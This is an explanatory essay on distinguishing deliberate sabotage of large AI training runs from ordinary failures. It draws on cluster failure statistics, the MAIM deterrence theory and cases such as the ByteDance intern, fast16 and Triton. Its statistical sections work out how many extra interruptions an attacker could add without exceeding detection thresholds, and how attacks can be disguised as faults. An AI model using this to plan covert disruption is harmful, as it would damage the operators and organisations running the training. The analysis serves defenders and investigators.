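# Distinguishing Sabotage from Ordinary Failure in AI Training Disruptions

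## What does it mean to tell sabotage from failure?

Sabotage of AI training is disruption or damage intended to delay, degrade or stop the training of a model. Ordinary failures, such as worn-out chips, dropped network links and software bugs, can have the same effects without anyone intending them. Large training runs often break down even when nobody is attacking them, so sabotage can be mistaken for ordinary failure. Telling the two apart is partly forensic work, because an investigator has to infer the cause from the symptoms. The distinction also matters in international politics, because some strategists expect states to interfere with each other's AI projects.

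### How a training run works

In a training run, computers spend weeks or months fitting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to data. The run takes place on a cluster, which consists of thousands of linked processors and their network, storage, power and cooling. Most of the processors are GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company ByteDance keeps its own runs going. It reports that Meta's Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters, occupied 16,384 GPUs for 54 days.

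A model of that size does not fit in one GPU's memory, so engineers split it across many GPUs. They also run several copies of the model and feed each copy different data. In each training step, every copy works out how the parameters should change to reduce the model's error on its share of the data. This proposed change is called the gradient. The copies pool their gradients and all apply the same update before the next step begins, which makes the machines depend on one another. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), a paper on locating faults in such jobs, explains that a step goes no faster than its slowest required participant and stops if any required participant stops, so one failed GPU can leave sixteen thousand working ones waiting. Smaller clusters have the same problem. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that training an openly documented model on 480 GPUs meant restarting the whole job whenever one GPU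 failed, and that the team kept four spare machines beside the sixty in use.

This picture fits the main phase of training best. In reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model makes attempts and learns from their scores, some machines generate attempts while others update the parameters. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which the machines generating attempts keep running while those updating the parameters recover.

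A training run can resume after a failure from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the run's state. It includes the parameters, the internal memory of the optimizer (the routine that turns gradients into updates) and anything else the job needs to resume, such as its place in the data. After a failure, the operators remove the faulty machine, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the steps since it was saved. Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes or 100 steps as typical intervals between checkpoints, while ByteDance's own system saves at every step and slows training by less than 0.9 percent. Finding out what broke often takes longer than repeating the lost steps. Checkpoints also limit what a saboteur can gain from a single crash. To set the victim back by more than a few hours, an attacker would have to strike repeatedly, damage the checkpoints or the site itself, or do harm that does not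 stop the run.

### The forms a disruption takes

An interruption stops the job and forces a restart from a checkpoint. Some interruptions come with an explanation. When a program runs out of memory, for example, the log shows which machine it happened on. But in a hang, every machine waits for a message that never arrives, with no explanation of the cause. Wang points out that the first machine to report a timeout may be a healthy one affected by a fault elsewhere.

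In a slowdown fault, the job keeps running, but more slowly than it should. Because the machines wait for each other, measurements of computing, communication and data loading all drop together, and the overall speed doesn't show which machine is causing the delay.

Silent data corruption is a wrong computed result that raises no error message. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found, in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, that it can look like harmless numerical noise but can also cause sudden spikes in the loss (the running measure of the model's error) or lasting errors in the parameters. The loss curve does not reliably reveal the corruption, since *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found parameters drifting away from their correct values while the loss stayed much the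 same. Because the copies of the model pool their gradients, one bad contribution spreads to all of them and can end up in the next checkpoint, making that checkpoint unsafe to restart from.

All of these can happen by accident or by design. A GPU may overheat because a pump wore out or because someone tampered with the cooling, and a wrong number may come from a defective chip or from someone altering the software that handles gradients. Computer scientists have an established vocabulary for this. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) classifies failures by what the user sees, including service that halts, comes at the wrong time or has the wrong content, which is close to the division above. It classifies the underlying faults separately and puts malicious ones in the same scheme as worn hardware and honest mistakes, so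 the visible failure alone does not establish whether anyone intended it.

A symptom such as a hang often doesn't show even which innocent cause produced it. Wan and colleagues traced 26 hangs in ByteDance's large jobs over one month, and attributed 21 to infrastructure and 5 to the engineers' own code. There is no reason to think that any of the 26 was an attack, but their table has only those two columns, so sabotage that successfully imitated a bug would have been counted in one of them.

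### Four separate questions

Discussions of a suspicious breakdown tend to run together four questions that need different evidence:

- **Detection:** is something wrong?
- **Diagnosis:** what caused it, and did somebody mean it to happen?
- **Attribution:** if somebody did, who?
- **Disclosure:** what can the victim, or a government, say about it in public?

A deliberate disruption is sabotage only if someone wanted to harm the training effort. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish deliberate faults from malicious ones. An operator who knowingly breaks a procedure to get through an emergency, for example, acts deliberately but means the system no harm. Engineers also often stop their own runs to change code or data, and such restarts made up about 17 percent of the incidents that ByteDance recorded over three months.

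Between detecting a fault and diagnosing its cause, engineers have to find the part to replace. They care about this step more than the other two, and they can complete it without learning why the part failed. ByteDance's system goes further and removes a whole group of suspect machines when finding the exact faulty one would take too long. This makes good economic sense, and it means that a run can recover before anyone has asked whether the fault was deliberate.

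An invented case shows how an investigation gets stuck. A company is training a model on 8,000 GPUs when, on day 31, the loss jumps. The engineers restart from the previous day's checkpoint, and a similar jump appears at a different step. They then run the same calculation on several machines that should give identical results, and machine 412 gives a different one once in every few thousand tries. The run recovers when they remove that machine, so they know where the fault was, but not whether someone caused it deliberately.

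Then a security engineer looks at the machine's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, and finds that its version differs from the one on neighboring machines and sets a lower voltage. A technician may have skipped this machine during an update, or somebody may have installed the odd version on purpose. The installation log goes back only 14 days, and the firmware file is older than that. More tests on the chip will not show which happened, because low voltage produces the same errors either way.

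Researchers who study industrial control systems have faced the same problem. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) describes a simulated oil well with 15 instruments and a program that assigns probabilities to normal operation, a fault, an environmental cause and an attack. Most simulated attacks disturb several sensors on one gateway, whereas most faults disturb a single sensor, which helps to tell them apart. But 30 percent of the attacks affect only one device, and the simulation draws the sizes of faults and attacks from the same range, so a single sensor drifting from wear looks statistically much like one that an attacker is slowly altering. Because the researchers built in this resemblance, the study shows what happens if attackers imitate faults but gives little evidence of how often they do.

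When the evidence fits both sabotage and failure, a record from elsewhere in the system can help tell them apart. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis* (2026) describes a test case in which the value measured in the field was about 1.16 million, while the network packet and the application's log both held about 1.43 million. The mismatch pointed to interference on the communication side, which the sensor's reading alone could not have revealed. For machine 412, the installation log might have provided similar evidence.

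### Who might do it, and how openly

Insiders, criminals, activists and states could all deliberately disrupt a training run. Avižienis and colleagues gave a similar list of intruders in 2004: hackers, vandals, corrupt insiders and agents of hostile governments. An insider has legitimate access and knows what ordinary failures on the cluster look like. A criminal who wants a ransom must eventually make contact, and an activist usually wants the public to notice, so both have reasons to reveal the act, though not necessarily their names. A state may want the disruption either noticed or hidden. The categories overlap, since a government can bribe or blackmail an employee.

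Existing threat models for AI companies rank attackers mainly by their resources. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which summarizes a report the security company produced with the research organization RAND, covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses five levels of attacker capacity. Both deal with theft. Unlike a thief, a saboteur doesn't have to move anything out of the company, and this difference matters for detection.

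Some attacks are overt. On October 8, 2026, a Ukrainian drone attack set fire to a data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, owned by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. The center shut down completely. It housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains neural networks, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Within days, drones hit two more Yandex centers, in Kaluga and in Vladimir, where the third supercomputer stood. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, reported serious damage at all three sites. A month later, Yandex said it could not recover 2.84 percent of its cloud customers' data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

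The drone strikes on Yandex were easy to tell from an equipment fault, but the answers did not all come at once. Antoniuk (2026) noted in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* that Yandex's Telegram notice on the first day mentioned a power outage and no drones, although Russian state media, citing the company, were already reporting an attack. Ukraine made no official comment that day. President Volodymyr Zelensky then said "we always respond in mirror-like fashion" without claiming the strikes, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. By October 12, Kyiv was calling the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers.

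The purpose is harder to determine than the cause. The Sasovo center shares its grounds with a machine-tool plant under Western sanctions, and at first it was unclear which of the two the drones were targeting. Later strikes make it more likely that the campaign was aimed at data centers, but these centers also ran payments, taxis and cloud storage, and Kyiv said it was retaliating, so the damage to AI training may have been a by-product. A covert attacker has to do less damage than this, but has a fair chance that the engineers will replace a part without suspecting sabotage.

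### Why the question became strategic

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on the sabotage of AI projects. They expect that a state which sees a rival close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, will disable the rival's project before it can finish. If every major power knows this, none has much to gain from a bid for sole dominance. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and consider it the default situation already. Their example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage and rises to covert sabotage, which includes degrading training runs and making GPUs fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider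 hostilities. If they are right, a government whose leading AI company reports unusually many hardware faults in a month has reason to ask whether sabotage caused them.

The paper says that training runs are non-deterministic and their outcomes are hard to predict even without bugs, "providing cover to many cyberattacks." Some of these attacks would leave few overt signs of intrusion and cause little diplomatic fallout. The same chapter also says each side's readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. This fits awkwardly with covert attacks, and whether an act that resembles a fault can also convey a threat is disputed.

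Unpredictable training outcomes would hide an attack that leaves the finished model somewhat worse than its developers had hoped, because they never knew exactly how good it would be. They would do little to hide an attack that makes GPUs fail more often. That kind of attack would have to be hidden among ordinary GPU failures, and the paper gives no figures for how often those occur.

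## How much ordinary failure is there for sabotage to hide in?

Since 2024, several operators of large clusters have published failure counts. These show how often training runs fail, how much that rate varies, and how many failures have no established cause. The number of unexplained failures matters more to a saboteur than the total.

### Failure rates in large clusters

The best-known count comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. Engineers had planned 47 of them, leaving 419 unexpected ones, or about one every three hours. Later papers sometimes quote a higher rate. For example, Wan and colleagues give 2.78 hours between hardware failures, but that is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware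 problems, which is one every four hours.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that a later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The Llama 3 run had 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server, so Meta seems to have made its clusters more reliable. Small clusters are no more reliable per server. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs, or about 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day.

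Estimates of how often clusters of 100,000 GPUs fail disagree. Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes, but their own rate of 2.3 implies one every 50 minutes at that size. The 18-minute figure is close to what an older rate of 6.5 implies. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that rate for one of Meta's research clusters. A network that spans several buildings may well fail more often per server, so either figure could be right. The expected number of ordinary failures in the largest clusters is therefore uncertain by a factor of almost three.

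These counts mostly leave out slowdown faults, which are also routine. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Hardware faults can slow a job for much longer.

### Failures without an established cause

Salpekar and colleagues list only 7 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, or 1 percent, as "unknown", but some of their other categories name a symptom rather than a cause. Sixty-one interruptions were timeouts in the software that passes data between GPUs, 39 were faults in the operating system's kernel, and 38 were system reboots. Together with the 7 unknowns, these make up 21 percent of the total. The kernel faults usually went away after a reboot, and the researchers say they may have come from hardware, software bugs or particular workloads.

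ByteDance's figures have a similar gap. About 11 percent of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted, or 13 percent excluding restarts that engineers chose to make, were hangs, slowdowns or invalid numerical results, whose causes they call "often elusive". In 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs, a plain restart cleared 22.7 percent of failures. Another 9.2 percent ended when ByteDance's system went back to an earlier version of the engineers' code, and the system attributed those failures to the newer code. When every diagnostic test comes back clean, the system treats the failure as a temporary fault, such as an unstable network link, and tries a plain restart. However, a saboteur who struck once and then stopped would also leave a machine that passes its tests and a job that restarts normally.

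Operators also get causes wrong. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) studied repairs in Google's data centers. When Nvidia's H200 GPU became generally available, Google's hand-written diagnostic rules were right in about 60 percent of repair jobs. A machine-learning system that Google built to replace them reached 94 percent four months later, so this weakness is shrinking. But the diagnoses counted as correct are partly guesswork, because experts work them out afterwards from the repair history. If a technician unplugged and reconnected several parts at once, it is hard to tell which one was at fault.

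Kokolis and colleagues attributed a failed job to a hardware problem if a health check had detected that problem in the job's last ten minutes or in the five minutes after it ended. Many hardware failures still had no attributed cause under this rule, and they warn that engineers commonly blame the wrong component.

If 21 percent of interruptions in a run like Llama 3 had no established cause, as in Meta's larger job, there would be about 12 such interruptions a week. They wouldn't be evidence of attacks, but attacks could also outnumber them, since engineers would record a well-disguised attack as an ordinary fault.

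### How many extra failures would stand out

If interruptions occur independently and at a steady average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average. Llama 3's training run had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about 54 a week, so the weekly standard deviation would be about 7.4. By a common convention, a count stands out when it is two standard deviations above the average. A saboteur would therefore have to cause about 15 extra interruptions in a week, or 27 percent more than usual, for the weekly count to stand out. Over the whole run, the standard deviation would be about 20.5, so 41 extra interruptions, or 10 percent more than usual, would be enough.

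In general, if the expected number of interruptions is N, the smallest excess that stands out is 2√N, or 2/√N of the baseline. This proportion falls as N grows, so a larger cluster or a longer observation period makes smaller proportional increases detectable.

An attacker who added exactly 15 interruptions a week would cross the threshold of 15 extra interruptions only about half the time, because random variation would keep the count below it in the other weeks. About 2 or 3 percent of weeks without sabotage would also cross it, causing about one false alarm a year. The threshold is 15 only if the operator knows the true average. If the operator has just one earlier week for comparison, the threshold rises to about 21 extra interruptions, because that week's count also varies by chance.

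Real failures also come in clusters, because one defective machine can stop a job repeatedly until somebody finds it. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors or silent data corruption, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers, so for statistical purposes they are closer to seven events than to 37. Simultaneous failures, however, are extremely rare according to Wan and colleagues, and ByteDance plans its supply of spare machines on the assumption that machines fail independently.

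If each underlying cause produces k interruptions, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √k and the smallest detectable excess becomes 2√(k/N). For those 37 interruptions, which averaged 5.3 per server, the threshold rises from 33 percent to 76 percent. It would be higher if a few servers caused most of the interruptions. The table compares independent interruptions with interruptions in groups of four.

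| Baseline | Expected interruptions | Extra needed if independent | Extra needed in groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 504 GPUs, 55 days | 17 | 8 (49%) | 16 (97%) |
| Llama 3, one week | 54 | 15 (27%) | 29 (54%) |
| Llama 3, 54 days | 419 | 41 (10%) | 82 (20%) |
| 100,000 GPUs, one week, at one failure every 18 minutes | 560 | 47 (8%) | 95 (17%) |

An investigator who ignored clustering could easily raise a false alarm. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of silent data corruption, notes that Meta attributed six of Llama 3's training interruptions to such corruption. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta's later 32,000-GPU job had 37 interruptions in a similar category. It used twice as many GPUs as Llama 3 and, judging by its failure rate, the count covers about 74 days. Scaling Llama 3's six for the extra GPUs and time gives an expected 16 or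 so. If failures were independent, 37 would be about five standard deviations above that. The later category also includes other numerical errors, but seven bad servers account for the excess without any attacker.

A saboteur who stayed below the threshold would gain little for the effort of breaking into a well-guarded cluster. The 32,000-GPU job lost between 3 and 5 percent of its time to failures. With a tenth more failures of the same kind, it would lose another 0.3 to 0.5 percent, or about five hours in 54 days.

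An attacker gains more from causing crashes when recovery is slow. Salpekar and colleagues found that an ordinary restart on 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, restarts that long leave less than half of the time for training, and an attacker who caused 10 percent more failures would lengthen the run by about 14 percent. Their new method lets most of the cluster continue while one part recovers, which cuts the lost time to 3 minutes per failure. The same attack would then lengthen the run by about 2 percent. Engineers who speed up recovery therefore also reduce what an attacker can gain from crashes, even if they don't have sabotage in mind.

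### Why the baseline is often unknown

These calculations depend on a baseline failure rate, which varies over time in real clusters. Kokolis and colleagues followed two of Meta's research clusters for 11 months. On the larger one, with 16,000 GPUs, even the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. For a job the size of Llama 3, that range corresponds to 36 to 251 interruptions a week.

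The reasons were ordinary. A driver bug caused most of the failures in late 2023. In spring 2024 the operators added a health check for a file storage problem, and the recorded failure rate rose because they could now see failures that had probably been happening already. That summer, a handful of servers with bad network links pushed the rate up again. The second cluster had the same basic design but an average failure rate of 2.3, compared with 6.5 on the first, perhaps because its users put less strain on the GPUs.

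Changes like these hide sabotage better than random variation does. Watching for longer reduces the effect of chance on the count but doesn't show whether the underlying rate has changed for an innocent reason.

New hardware is a particular problem because it has no failure history. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of openly released language models, says that training began on a cluster not yet in regular service, which made faulty GPUs more likely. Weak parts tend to fail early, so a high failure rate in the first weeks is normal, but nobody knows in advance how high. Wen and colleagues say it can take more than a year to gather enough repair data on a new machine type to train a good diagnostic model from scratch. After six months on the H200, they had seen only half as many distinct kinds of failure as on older machines. AI companies want the newest chips for their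 most ambitious runs, which are also the runs a rival would most like to disrupt, so those runs are likely to have the least reliable baselines for ordinary failure.

Software updates can change both the number and the kind of failures. In an earlier version of Meta's job, devices connected through PCIe, the standard link between components inside a server, had caused almost no trouble. In the 32,000-GPU job they caused 122 interruptions, 18 percent of the total, partly because a firmware bug left storage drives unable to accept new data. Tampering with firmware could cause a similar jump. ByteDance's engineers once traced a slowdown to one of their own diagnostic tools, which had removed a setting that held the GPUs at a fixed speed.

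The workload changes too. Wan and colleagues describe two production runs in which failures became more frequent toward the end. The engineers had just introduced training on longer texts, which brought new bugs, and the machines were also wearing out from prolonged use. These problems could explain the increase, so sabotage would be hard to detect from the number of failures alone.

Operators estimate the baseline for ordinary failure from their own past failures, so if sabotage began before the records did, the baseline already includes it.

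### When one event is enough

Counting interruptions is useful only against an attacker who has to strike many times. Destroying a site's power supply may stop training for months, but it adds only one interruption to a weekly total of about 54.

Counting a rare category of failure separately does not solve the problem. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had two interruptions from system cooling, and the engineers would have learned almost nothing from a third. For still rarer events, the two-standard-deviation rule does not work. If a site expects a serious fire once in fifty years, even an accidental fire is improbable in any given year, so the failure rate cannot show whether a particular fire was sabotage. The investigator has to weigh the evidence about that fire.

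Industry-wide records give some idea of how common such events are. In October 2026, DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reported on the Energy Incident Register, a public database compiled from published reports. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026) gives the figures as 8 incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 by the time of the count. Of the 93 incidents since 2010, 52 involved fire or overheating. Backup batteries and their power equipment were the most common source, with 22 incidents, followed by generators with 15. The published reports did not identify the failed equipment in 53 of the 93 incidents.

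The rise from 8 to 20 is slightly more than chance alone would normally produce. But there are many more data centers than in 2024, and journalists follow them more closely. The register does not measure the risk per site. ServerNews also cites the Uptime Institute, an industry body, as finding that data centers have become considerably more resilient over the past five years.

The register's record of past incidents is also still changing. Soon after the first count, it had grown from 93 entries to 174, but the number dated 2024 or later had risen only from 47 to 50. Nearly all of the additions were older incidents, so the apparent surge in recent years was partly due to thin records of earlier ones. New entries can change too. The Energy Incident Register's *Car crashes into transformer in Khairthal, Rajasthan, causing fire and power cut* (2026), an entry from November 2026, is labelled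 "provisional", the register's term for incidents published from first reports and checked again later.

The enlarged list also includes the fires at Yandex's data centers in Sasovo and Vladimir, which drones had attacked. Estimating a baseline rate for accidental fires requires removing known attacks like these, but any unidentified attacks will remain in the data.

### Simultaneous failures with one innocent cause

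When several machines or sites fail at the same moment, the cause may be a fault in something they share rather than coordinated sabotage. If machines fail independently, as ByteDance assumes, a job with 1,024 machines should lose more than four at once less than 1 percent of the time. But the company also plans for losing 32 machines together, because a single failed network switch can take out that many.

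The same thing happened on a much larger scale on July 22, 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., data centers in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing power from PJM, the largest electric grid in the United States. McLaughlin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, that the loss was more than 3 gigawatts, about 3 percent of the grid's demand, and that the cause was unknown. Sensors recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago, and the grid took about 10 minutes to settle.

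An ordinary explanation emerged within days. *Обвалена лінія електропередач виявила зростаючу проблему центру обробки даних зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, said that a power line near Washington failed and the voltage dipped. Data centers detected the dip and switched to backup power within seconds of each other. About 3.1 gigawatts of demand disappeared in roughly 30 seconds, which left the grid with too much electricity and made the voltage jump. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026) described the original fault as routine and said the grid's protective equipment cleared it correctly. PJM later called the event the largest of its kind in its history, and *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) gave the final figure as 3.8 gigawatts.

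The data centers had moved to backup power, so the event may not have interrupted any training. But on that first morning, an observer would have seen many separate sites leave the grid in the same half minute for no known reason. A coordinated attack might look the same. The sites disconnected together because they shared a grid and their equipment reacted to the dip in the same way.

Sixty data centers on the same grid had already disconnected at once in 2024, removing 1.5 gigawatts of demand. NERC, the grid reliability organization, investigated that event, and *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) treats it as the precedent for the one in July. Before treating simultaneous failures as a sign of coordination, an investigator would need to check what the affected machines or sites share, such as a power line, a network switch or a recent software update.

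## When has sabotage been mistaken for ordinary failure?

Engineers can also mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. The best-documented example from AI training happened at ByteDance in 2024. Two other examples come from outside AI: fast16, a malicious program that falsified engineering simulations, and Triton, which intruders planted in the safety equipment of a Saudi refinery.

### ByteDance, 2024

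Everyone involved now agrees that an intern at ByteDance interfered with other people's training jobs, but they disagree about how long it went on, how many people it affected and why he did it.

In October 2024, after posts about the case had spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance confirmed that an intern on its commercial technology team had "maliciously interfered" with model training and said it had dismissed him in August (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*). It said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models, and called reports of 8,000 affected GPUs and tens of millions of dollars in losses "seriously exaggerated" (Rogelberg, 2024). According to an internal notice from November 2024, quoted by the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), the intern interfered in June and July because he was dissatisfied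 with how the team's resources were allocated.

Anonymous posts that October, written on behalf of colleagues, alleged that two months of attacks had harmed nearly 30 employees and wasted almost a quarter's worth of their work. They also alleged that the intern had attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault, "pretending to be clueless" (quoted in Rogelberg). ByteDance's statement did not confirm the number of employees harmed or the account of the meetings.

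The fullest description of what the team saw came two years later, in October 2026, when five former colleagues signed a long public statement. According to Huxiu's summary, the trouble began in March 2024, when a small image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs would not train properly. A researcher downloaded a fresh copy of one component, and the problem went away. Nobody established what had been wrong with the old copy. Over the following months, a much larger video-generation project began to have trouble. At first its training stopped every day or two. Later it could hardly run for two or three hours, and the loss jumped so often that the team could not run meaningful experiments.

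The video project had far more failures than normal. It started with about as many GPUs as a neighboring project that used more than a thousand. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a job on 1,000 GPUs would fail about once every two days, which is close to what the team saw at first. The later rate of one failure every two or three hours was roughly 20 times as high. Some of the increase may have had ordinary causes, since the project later received more GPUs and experimental code crashes more often than mature code. But an increase that large was hard to miss, and the engineers noticed something was wrong but couldn't diagnose it.

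ByteDance engineers took the failures for random software faults, numerical errors or infrastructure problems. In 2024, Wu, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, cited a Chinese press report that one of the company's engineering teams could not determine the cause. According to the 2026 statement, nobody suspected a colleague, and the repeated failures led many people to doubt their own technical judgment.

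So staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle kept debugging. In the worst month or two, they took turns watching the training around the clock and held handover meetings every morning and evening. 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site also known as ifeng, describes them checking logs, rerunning jobs and trying to reproduce the failures on other machines. The faults came and went, so when training recovered after a change, nobody could be sure the change had fixed anything. The former colleagues also say the intern followed the troubleshooting discussions and adjusted his interference to whatever they were examining. If that is true, the usual method of ruling out causes one at a time could not have worked, because the cause was changing in response.

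The discovery was partly luck. On July 30, while looking into yet another failure, a team member noticed software on one machine that someone had plainly altered by hand. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had used it. TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports that when the team leader asked about the change, the intern said he had wanted to study the code. The team had no other direct evidence and let the matter rest. The next day, another colleague found files in the intern's directory that seemed designed to disrupt training. The engineers stopped their other work and compared the files with the failures of the previous months. Then the company's security staff questioned the intern.

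Accounts differ on how long the deception lasted. ByteDance's dates imply about two months, and the former colleagues' dates imply nearly five. In a podcast interview released on October 12, 2026, the intern said it lasted about ten days, during which he stopped or froze another intern's jobs about five times. He said that this person had been taking computing time from quieter colleagues and that the team leader had not dealt with it. He admitted that his own response was wrong, but denied touching anyone else's experiments or being short of GPUs himself. But company insiders cited in an earlier 凤凰网 report said that in 2024 he repeatedly denied the attack, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumors. In the podcast, he denied ever shifting the blame.

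The former colleagues' statement has some support. 凤凰网 checked three of the signatories and found that their public profiles matched the roles they claimed, and two were joint first authors on the video project, so they probably saw the failures themselves. This doesn't confirm every detail, and they wrote the statement to rebut the intern's account. ByteDance had the best access to the records, but its November notice came only weeks before it sued the intern.

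The lawsuit has not settled how long the interference lasted. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, another 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The court of first instance awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim and the apology, 凤凰网 reports. The intern called the award fair. ByteDance appealed, and in mid-October 2026 the appeal was still pending. Either ten days or five months of interference could breach an intern's contract, so the award does little to show which account is right.

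Another Beijing company identified the person responsible within a day. According to Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), an engineer there started a command on the afternoon of September 3, 2024, that deleted another department's AI models and training data, and then went home. Operations staff noticed, traced the command to his computer and stopped it after a little more than 17 hours, by which time it had affected about 89 terabytes. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison, and the sentence became final in June 2026. He had not tried to disguise what he did, and the command was still running when the staff looked for it. The ByteDance team, by contrast, was dealing with crashes and loss spikes, which every training team sees.

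### fast16, 2005

fast16 is much older, and nobody outside the target organization knows what its victims thought. The security company that discovered it dates its main component to August 30, 2005, in SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026). The program altered the results of high-precision calculations, and it left the computer otherwise working normally.

The Fast16 malware targeted engineers who used commercial software to simulate explosions. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that the program acted only when a simulation showed high explosives compressing the core of a nuclear weapon. It then replaced some of the true values with lower ones. The engineers would have seen results that fell short of the pressure needed for a chain reaction, even if the design worked in the real calculation. David Albright, a physicist who heads the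 Institute for Science and International Security, thinks the target was Iran's weapons program, though he cannot exclude other countries. He estimates that the simulation's graphs would not have looked unusual if the values were only 1 to 5 percent too low.

That estimate depends on the false values staying close to the true ones, and they may not have. Symantec's *Fast16*, the analysis that identified the targeted software, found that most of the distortion started small and grew as the simulated compression increased. In one variant, the values dropped almost immediately to a tenth of what they should have been. Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies, because the sabotage changed single values without changing others that should have moved with them. Symantec also leaves open whether a working design seemed to fail, a failing design seemed to work, or the results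 simply made no sense. In one of Symantec's tests, the simulated material compressed more than it should have.

The sabotage could have passed for ordinary failure in two ways. The engineers may have noticed nothing odd and concluded that their design was bad, or they may have noticed something wrong and blamed the software. Some indirect evidence supports the second possibility. fast16 could recognize up to ten different versions of the simulation programs, and its makers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec infers that the engineers may have gone back to the older version to look for the fault, and that the attackers then added support for it in response. If so, the engineers were right that the fault lay in the software, but they mistook sabotage for a bug introduced by the software's manufacturer.

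Symantec itself calls this evidence anecdotal. The inference assumes that the attackers added each version when they needed it, but the order could have other explanations. For example, a second group of engineers might have been using the older version all along.

Repeating the calculation on another computer, a natural check, would have given the same false answer because fast16 copied itself to other machines on the same network. SentinelOne points out that this would have made a wrong result look confirmed. The check would have worked only on a machine outside the infected network. Comparing results across a training cluster has the same weakness, since machines with the same altered software will produce matching results.

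The engineers also had less reason to suspect sabotage than they would today. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter Zero Day that people in 2005 still mostly trusted computers. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, did not become public until years later.

As far as anyone knows, the victims did not expose the program. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published files stolen from the US National Security Agency. They included a list of driver names that helped the agency's operators recognize other programs on a target's computer, and one of the names was fast16. That October someone uploaded a copy of the program to a public malware database, where almost no antivirus product flagged it. A SentinelOne researcher found the copy in 2019 but could not work out what it was for. He and a colleague eventually did so with the help of AI, and SentinelOne published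 the results in April 2026, more than 20 years after the program was created. Researchers had the complete code for about seven years before they could show what it had been sabotaging.

No public evidence shows how many simulations fast16 altered, what the engineers concluded from them, or whether they ever found the program, though the entry in the leaked list suggests that someone used it in real operations. Albright believes that it wasted time and damaged morale, but doubts that the false results ever reached a physical device. The case is a good example of how sabotage could pass for a failed design, but it is only weak evidence that this happened.

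### Triton, 2017

The refinery case is better documented. Petro Rabigh, a large refining and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, relies on safety controllers, which are computers that constantly check for dangerous conditions and shut equipment down automatically. On June 2, 2017, one of these controllers stopped the refinery, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022). E&E News reports that the shutdown happened on a Saturday, presumably June 3, and that everything else seemed to be working normally. The engineers therefore saw a safety device trip for no apparent reason, which a defective device would also do.

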